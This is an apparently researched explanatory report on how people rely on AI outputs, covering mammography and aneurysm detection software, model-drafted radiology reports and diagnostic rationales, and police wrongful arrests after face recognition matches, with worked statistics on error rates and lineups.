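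Ten of the scans had at least one false alarm. Without AI, the three inexperienced radiologists were certain in 19 of 30 ratings that there was no aneurysm where the software would put its false mark. With the mark on screen, they were certain in seven. They also recommended a follow-up MRI 21 times instead of nine. The three very experienced neuroradiologists were certain in 19 of 30 ratings both with and without AI.

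The inexperienced radiologists also gained the most from the software. They found 69% of the aneurysms without it and all of them with it. But the researchers had selected scans for the software's correct marks and false alarms, not for aneurysms that it missed, so the test could reveal little about the failure that mattered most in Nottingham. Across all nine radiologists, sensitivity rose from 88% to 97%, specificity stayed at 79%, and average reading time fell from 179 to 136 seconds. Two senior neuroradiologists, who agreed on every scan, provided the reference answers, and the most reliable imaging method confirmed only one case.

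The radiologists' comments help explain why they treat marks and missing marks differently. Two said they would feel obliged to follow up a mark for legal reasons, even if they doubted there was an aneurysm. One noted that a mark also unsettles the doctors who order the scans, so a radiologist who disagrees with it has to justify the disagreement. Radiologists do not have to justify agreeing with software that marked nothing. Many of the nine assumed that the manufacturer had designed the program to miss very little, and worried little about aneurysms it might have overlooked.

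AuntMinnie reports that the Nottingham team wants manufacturers to prioritize reducing missed cancers, because readers may dismiss false alarms. The team also asks them not to increase the number of marks, since the median reading took 34 seconds with four or more marks and 25 seconds with none. Meeting both requests requires a more accurate system, because lowering a given system's threshold marks more cancers but also more normal tissue. The Munich results suggest that junior readers would not dismiss all of those false marks.

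### How much readers must gain on the other cancers

Readers can lose cancers that the software misses and still find more overall, if they gain enough on the cancers it marks. Take 1,000 cancers, of which the software misses 100. At the Nottingham rates, readers would find 71 of these 100 on their own but only 39 with AI, a loss of 32. To make up for it, they must find 32 more of the other 900, a gain of about 3.6 percentage points. In general,

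gain needed = share missed × drop in sensitivity ÷ (1 − share missed)

If the software misses 5% of cancers, the gain needed on the cancers it detects is 1.7 points, and if it misses 20%, the gain needed is 8 points. In the Nottingham test set the software missed 14 of 40 cancers (35%), so the gain needed would be 17 points. Readers who already find 85% of the cancers the software detects could gain at most 15 points.

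The 32-point drop may be too high an estimate for ordinary screening, because it depends on how many of the missed cancers readers would have found alone. Two in three mammograms in the Nottingham set showed cancer, and readers recalled women freely. Even when they read without AI, they wrongly recalled most of the normal cases that the software had marked. Routine readers recall far fewer women and find fewer cancers. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a 2026 evaluation of Google's mammography system, reports that the first reader at five NHS screening services found 43.7% of cancers, measured against 39 months of follow-up.

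If routine readers found 40 of the 100 missed cancers on their own and lost the same proportion with AI as the Nottingham readers, they would lose 18 instead of 32. A gain of two percentage points on the other 900 would then offset that loss.

### Sweden's MASAI trial

Experiments with a few dozen mammograms cannot show whether the gain is large enough in practice. Clinics in the United States widely adopted an earlier generation of detection software, but Pesapane notes that later studies of hundreds of thousands of women did not find the expected benefit. The strongest evidence on the current generation comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI between April 2021 and December 2022.

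In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, the software first scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious regions for them. Sánchez reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the control group, and that radiologists' reading workload was 44% lower in the AI group.

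A higher count at screening could still hide cancers that readers missed because of the software. Many of those would appear later as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screening rounds or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published the final results on these in January 2026:

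| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial was designed to test whether AI raised the interval cancer rate by more than 20%, and it ruled that out. It did not establish that AI lowers the rate. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 with AI, with an uncertainty range from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more.

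Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The published rates imply that the AI group had about 75 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the additional cancers might have surfaced after the two years, and finding those early could help the women concerned. Others might never have caused symptoms, but they still raise the measured sensitivity. The trial did not measure such overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

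### Why the trial and the experiments can both be right

MASAI measured the net effect of an entire workflow, while the Nottingham study isolated the cases in which the software had failed. If AI makes readers worse on a small share of cancers and better on the rest, a trial like MASAI can show a benefit even when an experiment focused on the software's failures shows harm. The mix of cases also affects results in laboratory experiments. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, another eye-tracking experiment, 12 radiologists who read 150 mammograms were more accurate overall with AI.

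MASAI's published totals do not separate the cancers that the software failed to flag. A radiologist working without the software might have caught some of the roughly 82 interval cancers in the AI group. Screening data from Norway suggest that these may be among the cancers to which the software gave lower scores. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that the version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of cancers found by screening, but to only 45.0% of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, a single radiologist would read the mammograms with lower scores, very few of which would contain cancer. People tend to miss more targets when targets are rare, and Diagnostic Imaging (2025) quotes the vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe raising this concern about mammograms sorted by software.

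Routine use can also encourage faster reading of these low-risk cases. In Germany's screening programme, one AI viewer listed examinations tagged "normal" so that radiologists could read them quickly one after another. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that some radiologists read the "normal" examinations in this viewer, then switched to other software for the rest. This distorted the comparison between readings with and without AI, so the researchers had to change their analysis. MASAI avoided this problem by assigning women at random.

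A good trial result is also specific to the software and setting tested. When researchers ran Google's system on live cases at 12 NHS sites, without letting it influence care, the images differed so much from the earlier ones that the researchers had to reset the system's threshold. Hall quotes an editorial on the Nottingham study by Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna, who warns that even experienced radiologists might overlook a change in performance after an update to the software or the X-ray machine. She recommends that each institution regularly test its system on a separate set of images that represent its own patients.

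Using detection software may also change readers' own skills. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who look for growths in the bowel on live video. In examinations without AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before their centres introduced detection software and in 22.4% afterwards. The comparison covers only the three months before and after the change and was not randomised, so other factors could explain the drop. If radiologists lost skill in the same way, they would find fewer of the cancers that software misses. Comparing their readings with and without AI would then understate the harm, because the unaided readings would also have worsened.

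England launched a larger trial in November 2026. It will cost £10 million and include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). With that many women, researchers could count the cancers that the software left unmarked and compare how often readers found them with and without the software's marks on screen.

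## Radiologists working with model-written reports and explanations

Detection software marks a spot on an image, while multimodal models can now draft the written report that a radiologist sends to other doctors. The radiologist corrects and signs the draft. A draft for one chest X-ray may state that the heart is enlarged, that fluid surrounds the left lung, that the right lung is clear and that the ribs are intact. Each statement is a perceptual claim about a different part of the image.

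Because a draft report makes many claims, even a small error rate per claim leaves many drafts with an error. If a draft makes ten claims, and each independently has a 98% chance of being right, about 18% of drafts will contain at least one error (1 − 0.98¹⁰).

As with marks on an image, radiologists can catch invented findings more easily than omitted ones. If the model overlooks a nodule, the draft either does not mention it or contains only a general sentence such as "the lungs are clear". Because the report already reads as finished, the radiologist has little reason to search the image for more.

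### How often the drafts are wrong

In *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) used five models to draft reports on chest X-rays from 478 emergency patients in Seoul. Three chest radiologists rated the drafts and the hospital radiologists' own reports without knowing which was which. Below, a "serious miss" is one that a rater considered both unacceptable and clinically significant.

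| Source of the report | Serious miss | Hallucination | Clear language | Median length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital radiologists | 13.9% | 0.1% | 78.1% | 5 words |
| AIRead | 5.3% | 0.3% | 82.9% | 10 words |
| MedGemma | 16.8% | 5.4% | 69.7% | 275 words |
| MAIRA-2 | 24.5% | 17.4% | 78.4% | 19 words |
| MedVersa | 25.9% | 12.3% | 88.4% | 46 words |
| Lingshu | 43.0% | 11.0% | 88.0% | 32 words |

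Clear writing was a poor guide to accuracy. Lingshu's reports were among the clearest, but they had the most serious misses and mentioned none of the nine cases of pneumothorax (air around a lung, which can make it collapse).

The hallucination rates would be higher under a broader definition. Lim and colleagues counted only information that no single frontal X-ray could supply, such as a comparison with an earlier image. When MedVersa reported a pneumothorax that was not there, they counted it as a false positive, not a hallucination. Eun Kyoung Hong, a chest radiologist at Stanford, uses a similarly narrow definition. In her comparison of four models, hallucination rates still ranged from 5% to 55%, according to RSNA's *AI and Chest X-Rays*.

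AIRead did better than the hospital's radiologists, but at least one author is affiliated with its maker, Soombit.ai, and a doctors' strike had increased the radiologists' workload for part of the period. About one in 19 of AIRead's drafts still had a serious miss, so catching these errors depends largely on the person who signs the report.

### What happens when radiologists edit a draft

Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, had one qualified radiologist and two trainees each report on 20 chest CT scans. They started from a draft report for half of the scans and from the usual template, which describes a normal chest, for the other half. GPT-4 had written the drafts from the original reports and put one to three deliberate errors into half of them.

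An experienced radiologist looked for clinically significant errors in the final reports. Reports averaged 0.27 such errors with drafts and 0.38 with the template, a difference that chance could easily explain. The median time per report fell from 573 seconds with the template to 435 with drafts.

These averages work out to about eight errors in 30 reports with drafts and 11 in 29 with the template. Since around 15 of the 30 drafts contained at least one planted error, the readers probably removed many of the planted errors. But the averages combine planted errors that readers left in with mistakes they made themselves, so they do not give a detection rate.

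The display may also have helped only with invented findings, which stood out because it highlighted every abnormal finding in a draft, right or wrong. When a draft omitted a finding, the template's normal wording stayed in place without a highlight. Four of the seven authors worked part-time for a radiology AI company.

Northwestern Medicine, a group of 12 hospitals in and around Chicago, has tried model-written drafts of X-ray reports in routine care. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) compared 11,980 X-ray readings that used a draft with 11,980 earlier readings by the same radiologists. The average documentation time fell by 15.5%, from 189 to 160 seconds, while a control group of radiologists who did not use the drafts showed no change. Reviewers rated 400 reports of each kind, without knowing which had started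 as drafts, and found no difference in clinical accuracy.

The radiologists typically made 31 changes per 100 words of draft for chest X-rays and 63 for other X-rays, though some of these changes were surely stylistic.

A review of this size can miss a modest rise in serious errors. If 5% of unaided reports contained one, chance could shift the difference between two groups of 400 by about three percentage points either way. Huang and colleagues also counted addenda, which radiologists attach to a signed report to correct it, and found 17 with drafts and 16 before. But a radiologist writes an addendum only if somebody notices the error. The study was also not randomised, and radiologists may have used drafts more often for simpler X-rays.

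Drafts can also catch human mistakes. During the Northwestern study, a program searched the drafts for unexpected pneumothoraces but did not send its alerts to anyone. One of the patients it identified had gone home from the emergency department after a first reading missed a large pneumothorax. The hospital called the patient back six hours later.

Less experienced radiologists may benefit from model-written drafts. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, two junior radiologists reported on each patient independently, one with a draft and one without. Reports written with drafts had an average quality score of 4.36, compared with 4.12 for the others, and their scores varied less. A senior radiologist revised all the reports before other doctors used them, so patients did not depend on the junior radiologist's check alone.

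*AI Drafts Cut Radiology Report Errors* (Yesil, 2026) describes a newer evaluation of Aidoc's drafting tool on more than 20,000 CT scans and chest X-rays. Radiologists made significantly fewer major errors with the tool. As with the MASAI trial of mammography software, such an average can include large gains on good drafts and losses on bad ones.

The research is still weak overall. Huang, Zhu and Ni (2026), in *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, reviewed 101 studies and judged none to be at low risk of bias. The studies measured such different things that the reviewers could not combine their results.

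### When radiologists approve more drafts unchanged

Revising a draft can take as much effort as writing a report from scratch, as Hong told RSNA. Radiologists therefore save the most time on drafts they sign without changes.

Hong also led an experiment in which five radiologists used drafts from a research model to report on 756 chest X-rays, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*. Over the experiment, the share of drafts they approved without edits rose from 54.6% to 60.2%, and the time per X-ray fell from 25.8 to 19.3 seconds.

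Perhaps the radiologists learned when to trust the model and stopped rewording sentences that were already right. Many edits probably are unnecessary, since the raters in the Seoul comparison considered only 43.5% of the hospital radiologists' own reports acceptable without any changes. But the radiologists may also have started to check less carefully. The approval rate cannot separate these explanations, because it combines two kinds of decision:

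approval rate = share of drafts that are right × approval of right drafts + share that are wrong × approval of wrong drafts

Suppose 70% of the drafts are entirely correct. The table shows two ways approval could then rise from 54.6% to about 60%.

| | Right drafts approved | Wrong drafts approved | All drafts approved | Wrong drafts approved per 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 75% | 7% | 54.6% | 21 |
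| Later, with learned trust | 83% | 7% | 60.2% | 21 |
| Later, with weaker checking | 75% | 26% | 60.3% | 78 |

To find out which of these happened, researchers would have to know which drafts were wrong. They could include drafts with known errors at the same rate early and late in the experiment, and count how many the radiologists approve in each period. They should count invented and omitted findings separately, because a radiologist might keep checking what the draft states but stop looking for what it leaves out. The X-rays would need to be in random order in case the later ones were easier.

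Another test would be to switch to a worse model partway through without telling the radiologists. Those who had learned when to trust the drafts should approve fewer of them after the switch, while those who had stopped checking would approve nearly as many as before.

Hong's team cautioned that approving more drafts did not necessarily affect the accuracy of the final reports, and called for studies of whether long exposure changes what radiologists will accept. Acceptance rates also differ between radiologists. In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, three radiologists using the same tool accepted 68%, 66% and 41% of its text suggestions. Nobody can tell whether the third radiologist was too strict or the other two too lenient without knowing which suggestions were right.

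Some reported times leave radiologists little time to search the image. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, the median time to produce a chest X-ray report fell from two minutes to 32 seconds with AI, and to 12 seconds for X-rays categorised as normal. Volunteers in the Fudan experiments took about 12 seconds to judge a single wrong sentence about a photograph. Radiologists recognise a normal chest much faster than a volunteer could, so 12 seconds may be enough, but confirming that would require counting the findings they missed.

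### Four commercial tools for chest X-rays

AI tools can also make radiologists faster and more confident without making them more accurate. A 2026 study at the Technical University of Munich had five radiologists, with one to six years of experience, read chest X-rays from 1,200 patients. Each radiologist read them once without AI and once with each of four commercial tools, with at least two weeks between sessions. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy* reports that with AI, three of the five read each case 6 to 17 seconds faster, and four felt more confident.

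None of the tools improved overall accuracy. Some radiologists became less accurate at identifying lung nodules and fluid around the lungs with certain tools because they reported more false positives.

Some of those false positives may have been real findings. The researchers checked the readings against the original clinical reports, and against CT scans where they had them. Clinical reports can miss a lot. At the Seoul emergency department, the radiologists' reports mentioned only 43% of the cases of fluid around the lungs that a CT scan showed, while AIRead's drafts mentioned 68%. If the Munich reports had similar gaps, a radiologist who correctly found fluid with the help of AI could have been marked wrong.

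### Explanations and wrong diagnoses

A model can also explain its suggested diagnosis, which in principle gives the radiologist something to check. Regulators have recommended explanations for this reason. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an early test of them, a 2023 study in which 572 hospital clinicians judged the causes of patients' breathing failure from case notes and chest X-rays. They were right 73% of the time without AI and 61.7% of the time with advice from a deliberately biased model. When the same model also gave image-based explanations, accuracy was 63.9%, an increase that could be due to chance.

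A study from Seoul National University Hospital, published in *Radiology* in August 2026, examined the written rationales that AI gives for its diagnoses. Ten readers diagnosed 100 chest cases from X-rays, CT, MRI or PET scans. According to RT Medical's *Expertise is what separates help from trap*, the cases came from a Korean teaching collection and the readers chose from a list of possible diagnoses. They worked first without AI, then in a second session with one of two AI setups, chosen at random, which suggested a diagnosis and gave a rationale.

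OpenAI's GPT-5 was right in 76% of cases when given clinical details and a radiologist's written description of the images. The older GPT-4o, given the same clinical details and the images themselves, was right in 27%. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* attributes the higher accuracy to the descriptions, but the newer model may account for some of it.

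The researchers reported their results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a 50% chance means odds of 1 and a 75% chance means odds of 3. An odds ratio is the number by which a factor multiplies the odds. An odds ratio of 1.71 raises a 50% chance to 1.71 ÷ 2.71 = 63%, and a 10% chance to 16%.

| Factor | Outcome | Odds ratio | A 50% chance becomes |
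|---|---|---|---|
| Better-written rationale | Reader accepts a wrong suggestion | 1.71 | 63% |
| Better-written rationale | Reader rejects a correct suggestion | 0.79 | 44% |
| More expert reader | Reader accepts a wrong suggestion | 0.54 | 35% |
| More confident reader | Reader accepts a wrong suggestion | 0.80 | 44% |
| More expert reader | Reader uses the suggestion well | 2.06 | 67% |
| More confident model | Reader uses the suggestion well | 3.82 | 79% |

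Better writing made readers more willing to follow the model whether it was right or wrong. If readers would otherwise accept half of the correct suggestions and half of the wrong ones, a better rationale leads them to accept about six more of every 100 correct suggestions and about 13 more of every 100 wrong ones. At those rates, readers benefit overall only if the model is right more than about 69% of the time. The GPT-5 setup was slightly above that level and the GPT-4o setup far below it. This calculation somewhat overstates the harm, because a reader who rejects a wrong suggestion may still choose another wrong diagnosis.

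In one case, a 50-year-old woman with a lump on her chest wall had a solitary fibrous tumour of the pleura, the membrane around the lungs. The model suggested synovial sarcoma, a different tumour, and supported this by describing a well-defined nodule that extended from the pleura into the space between the ribs. The rationale scored four out of five for quality, and four of the five readers accepted the diagnosis. If the description was accurate, the model's mistake was inferring synovial sarcoma from it, and comparing the rationale with the scan would not have exposed that mistake.

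In another case, a good rationale helped readers reach the correct diagnosis. Three of five initially missed mucormycosis, a dangerous fungal infection, in a 61-year-old man with diabetes. All five chose it after the model suggested it with a rationale that scored five out of five.

The researchers did not assign good and bad rationales at random, so the odds ratio of 1.71 may not be entirely due to the writing. A wrong diagnosis that fits the images well is easier to argue for, and readers might accept it even without the argument. A study could better separate these effects by showing different readers the same wrong diagnosis with a strong rationale, a weak one or none.

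Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, varied the explanations at random. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each from a medical journal's image quiz. One group worked without AI, and the other three saw GPT-4's answers in different formats.

| Format | Model right | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
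|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 25% to 31% |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps radiologists identify and correct the model's errors. It did so compared with the ranked list, which may have discouraged radiologists from considering diagnoses not on it. But radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

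The advantage of step-by-step reasoning over the bare diagnosis seems to have come mostly from correct answers. The model was right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step, and radiologists followed its correct diagnoses 91% to 94% of the time, compared with 81% to 90% for the bare diagnosis. An analysis that adjusted for the model's accuracy still favoured the reasoning, but the advantage was no longer clear when the researchers looked only at cases where the model was right in every format or wrong in every format. The figures for wrong diagnoses are also uncertain, because the model made only four to seven of them in each format.

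The model alone was more accurate on these cases than any group of radiologists, so overriding it also made them reject some correct answers. In both experiments, a written explanation mainly made radiologists more likely to accept the model's diagnosis. The Seoul results suggest that expertise protects against accepting wrong diagnoses. They don't test RT Medical's advice to record a diagnosis before consulting the model, because every reader did so. In the Milan mammography experiment, deciding first gave little protection.

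### Sources and descriptions that readers can check

Models can also cite sources for their answers, but checking these takes time. In *Human-AI collaboration in large language model-assisted brain MRI differential diagnosis*, a model that searched the internet cited an average of 13 sources per case, which the researchers considered too many for readers to verify one by one. Even with these sources, 5.4% of the answers contained hallucinations.

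In some systems, such as the GPT-5 setup in Seoul, the radiologist examines the images instead of the model. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI diagnostic aid helps novice MRI readers but experts not so much* covers a study in which readers described 40 brain scans in their own words and GPT-4.1 suggested diagnoses from those descriptions. The quality of the descriptions limited the quality of the suggestions. With descriptions by specialists in brain imaging, GPT-4.1 and two other models reached 79% to 84% accuracy.

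This arrangement avoids hallucinations about the image because the model makes no claims of its own about what the image shows. But its suggestions cannot independently check what the reader sees. If the reader overlooks a lesion, the model has no information about it.

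## Police officers acting on face recognition matches

A police officer who receives a face recognition result can look at both photographs, just as a radiologist can look at a scan. But comparing the photographs is less conclusive, because two different people can look alike in a blurry picture. Officers usually need other evidence, such as phone records, receipts or statements from people who know the man, to establish whether he was at a crime scene.

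### How a face search works

A search starts from a probe image, a picture of the unknown person that often comes from a surveillance camera. In the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), civil liberties lawyers suing on behalf of a Florida man, Robert Dillon, describe what happens next:

1. The software finds the face in the probe image and may resize or enhance it.
2. It converts the face into a template, a set of numbers that represents the features.
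3. It compares this template with the template of every photograph in a gallery, such as a collection of mugshots and driving licence photos, and calculates a similarity score for each.
4. It returns the most similar faces as a list of candidates, which can contain dozens or even hundreds.

Unless the software requires a minimum score, it always ranks somebody first, even when the person in the probe image is not in the gallery. If a list names ten different people, at least nine are wrong. The right person may also be far down the list.

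The galleries of images that police search can be huge. FACES, a system run by the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office in Florida, held more than 38.5 million images in 2022, and at least 196 law enforcement agencies could search it. Clearview AI, a company that collects photographs from websites and social media, has more than 60 billion images, according to PPC Land's *AI facial recognition locked up the wrong woman for 5 months*.

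Many systems return only faces that score above a threshold. The number of innocent people who clear it depends on the false match rate, which is the share of comparisons between two different people that score above the threshold:

expected false candidates = gallery size × false match rate

At a false match rate of one in 10 million, a search of 38.5 million images would return about four false candidates on average, and a search of 60 billion would return 6,000. A higher threshold would shorten the list but could leave out the right person.

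The false match rate is an average, and the ACLU of Florida notes that tests have repeatedly found higher rates for people of colour, women, older people and young people. Results are also less reliable when the probe image is poor. Gallery photos usually show a well-lit face looking straight at the camera, while a surveillance still may show one in shadow and at an angle.

### Why a 93% match is not a 93% chance

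Some systems report the similarity score as a percentage and others as a number up to 1,000, so the percent sign only reflects a choice of scale. How strongly a high score supports a match depends heavily on the size of the gallery.

Suppose the false match rate is again one in 10 million, and there is a 45% chance that the right person is in the gallery and clears the threshold. The last column gives the share of all returned candidates, over many such searches, who are the right person.

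| Images in the gallery | Right candidates per search | False candidates per search | Candidates who are the right person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.45 | 0.001 | 99.8% |
| 1 million | 0.45 | 0.1 | 82% |
| 38.5 million | 0.45 | 3.85 | 10% |

A candidate from a search of the smallest gallery would almost certainly be the right person, while a candidate with the same score from the largest gallery probably would not. These rates are invented, and the table leaves out the fact that a larger gallery is more likely to contain the right person. But even if the right person always appeared, only about one in five candidates from the largest gallery would be correct.

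### Why comparing the photographs is a weak check

Suppose a detective suspects a man because his van was near the scene, and then finds that he looks like the person on camera. If only one man in a thousand looks that similar, the resemblance is strong evidence. If a face search produced the candidate instead, noticing the resemblance adds very little, because the search chooses people who look similar and even a wrong candidate will usually resemble the person on camera.

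Differences between the photographs are more useful than similarities. A difference in scars, tattoos or build can rule a candidate out, particularly if the face recognition template does not capture it. An officer comparing the photographs should therefore look for such differences, although a blurry still may hide them.

People are also bad at this comparison. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested it with a system that screens passport applications for fraud. Participants compared a photograph with similar faces that the software had selected from a large passport database, and decided which, if any, showed the same person. They made errors more than half the time with adults and more than 60% of the time with children.

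Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students. Specially trained facial examiners outperformed both groups by 20 percentage points, so training or careful selection can help where practice alone does not. Even so, the ACLU puts professional examiners' average error rate in simulated tasks like this at about 30%. Passport photographs are also much clearer than most surveillance stills.

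An earlier verdict on the same faces shifts people's judgment as well. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, had 376 volunteers rate how similar pairs of faces were. Some first saw a label stating that a computer or another person had judged the faces to be the same person or different people. The labels moved ratings by a full step on the response scale.

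The volunteers still paid attention to the faces, and they could tell matching pairs from non-matching ones as well with labels as without. The labels instead changed how much similarity they required before they considered a pair a match. If this also happens to police officers, telling them to look more carefully would not correct it. It would be better to have someone compare the faces without knowing what the software reported.

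The labels had the same effect whether they supposedly came from a computer or a person, although the volunteers trusted people less. This matters because the officer in charge of a case often hears about a match from a colleague.

In five experiments, Carragher and Hancock (2023) showed people the decisions of a simulated face recognition system that was more than 90% accurate. *Simulated automated facial recognition systems as decision-aids in forensic face matching tasks* reports that people did better with the system's decisions than without them, but never as well as the system alone. Participants overruled many of its correct decisions and often failed to correct the wrong ones, even when the system erred only on pairs of faces that people normally find easy.

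Carragher and Hancock's results don't justify letting the software decide alone in a police search. Their participants judged one pair of faces at a time, as a border officer does when comparing a traveller with a passport photo. A search through millions of faces produces wrong candidates who look far more like the suspect than a random stranger would.

### Robert Dillon

Dillon is a commercial crabber from Fort Myers, Florida. Police arrested him in August 2024 on suspicion of trying to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from his home. The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, and its Florida branch sued on his behalf on June 10, 2026, according to ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach*. The account below consists of allegations from his amended complaint of July 2026.

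Shortly before midnight on November 2, 2023, a man at the restaurant repeatedly asked a girl under 12 whether she wanted to leave with him. The next morning, an officer watched the surveillance footage and took two pictures of the computer screen with his phone. In the pictures, the man's face is partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. Photographing a screen also adds glare, distorts colours and loses detail that a copy of the video file would have kept.

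The investigator, Scott O'Connell, sent pictures from the footage to nearby agencies. The complaint alleges that these were the phone pictures, and that James Walters, a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, ran them or similar images through a face recognition program without checking whether they were good enough. Walters emailed O'Connell on December 15, and O'Connell's notes describe "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon.

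Walters allegedly did not mention how many candidates the search had returned, what they had scored or how poor the image was. O'Connell could not judge how much weight to give a score of 93 without this information, and nothing indicates that he asked for it.

O'Connell phoned Dillon the same day. Dillon denied any involvement and said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach, apart from passing the exit on the highway. He also described a scar from skin cancer that runs from his hairline to his nose. As Dillon remembers it, O'Connell was looking at Dillon's mugshot and the surveillance footage during the call, and replied that he was convinced it was Dillon.

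In January 2024, another officer showed six photographs to the restaurant's manager, who chose Dillon's and wrote that she was "100%" sure. Nobody showed the girl any photographs. The file has no further entries for more than six months. On July 31, O'Connell applied for an arrest warrant, citing the 93% match and the manager's identification, and a judge signed the warrant the next day.

According to the complaint, the application left out most of what spoke against the match:

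- The manager had described the man as a regular customer whom she had seen several times, although Dillon lived more than 300 miles away.
- She had been busy that night and had not seen or heard all of the man's interaction with the girl.
- Licence plate readers had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles anywhere in the county on the day of the incident, the day before or the day after.
- Dillon had denied being there and had described his scar.
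- The probe image was of poor quality.

A guilty man would probably also deny the crime, and plate readers can miss a car or a visitor who came some other way. The manager's description of the man as a regular customer is much harder to reconcile with the match. She was the only witness who identified Dillon, and if she was right that the man came in often, he was very unlikely to be someone from Fort Myers. The application included her identification but omitted her statement that the man was a regular customer.

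Other evidence might have identified the man in the footage. It shows him collecting food he had not ordered at the counter, so he had probably ordered through an app or online, which would leave a payment or account record. If he was a regular customer, older footage might also show him more clearly. Dillon's lawyers allege that the police never looked for either.

Dillon spent a night in jail and pledged the title to his truck to get out. The State Attorney's Office dropped the charges on October 24, 2024, 59 days after the arrest.

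### How a lineup repeats the software's error

The warrant application presented the software match and the manager's choice as two pieces of evidence that agreed, but the lineup was very unlikely to produce a different result. The software had picked Dillon because he resembled the man in the footage. As the ACLU explains, police then put such a candidate in a lineup with "fillers", photographs of people known to be innocent, chosen because they look like the candidate. The candidate is therefore likely to look more like the culprit than any of the fillers do, and a witness who picks the face closest to her memory will then pick him even if he is innocent.

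The value of an identification depends on how often a witness would choose the suspect in each case:

odds after the lineup = odds before × (chance she picks him if guilty ÷ chance she picks him if innocent)

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the candidate is the culprit, as for the largest gallery in the table above, and a witness picks the real culprit 60% of the time. If she would pick an ordinary innocent suspect 10% of the time, her choosing the candidate raises the chance that he is guilty from 10% to 40%. If he looks so much like the culprit that she would pick him half the time even if he were innocent, the chance rises only to about 12%.

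The witness's confidence doesn't help much, because a strong resemblance can also make her confident. In Jacksonville Beach, the manager had seen the man several times, but two months later she still mistakenly chose Dillon with certainty.

The ACLU counts 15 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States that followed incorrect face recognition results. In more than half of them, a witness picked the wrongly matched person from a set of photographs, so a witness's agreement does not prove that a match is correct. An error rate cannot be calculated from these cases because nobody has counted how many searches led to correct arrests or how many wrongful arrests never became public.

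Police could make the lineup fairer by choosing fillers who look as much like the person in the footage as the candidate does. Fillers must be known to be innocent, so the other people on the candidate list are unsuitable, because one of them might be the culprit. It is safer to look for evidence that doesn't depend on the face, such as a payment or a phone's location.

### Angela Lipps and Jason Killinger

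Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, was arrested in July 2025 for bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota. According to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026), cameras had recorded a woman in several banks, and she had used a fake ID. An investigator in the neighbouring city of West Fargo ran the photograph on the ID through face recognition software, which returned Lipps's social media photo as a possible lead.

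A fake ID adds another source of error. Even if the software had correctly identified the person pictured on the card, that would not prove she was the woman who carried it into the banks.

FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother jailed after AI facial recognition misidentifies her in fraud case* reports that an officer then reviewed Lipps's social media and decided that she was a good enough match. Dave Zibolski, Fargo's police chief at the time, called his department's further steps "independent of AI", according to PPC Land. But comparing her pictures with the suspect's only rechecks the resemblance that had led the software to her. Lipps alleges that she and the woman in the footage differed in build, facial features and tattoos, so a careful comparison might have ruled her out.

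She spent a total of six months in jail in Tennessee and North Dakota, according to her complaint, as Coen (2026) reports in *Woman files $10 million lawsuit against City of Fargo and Police detective*. The match does not account for all of that time. ABC News notes that during part of her time in Tennessee, authorities there were resolving alleged probation violations from an unrelated matter.

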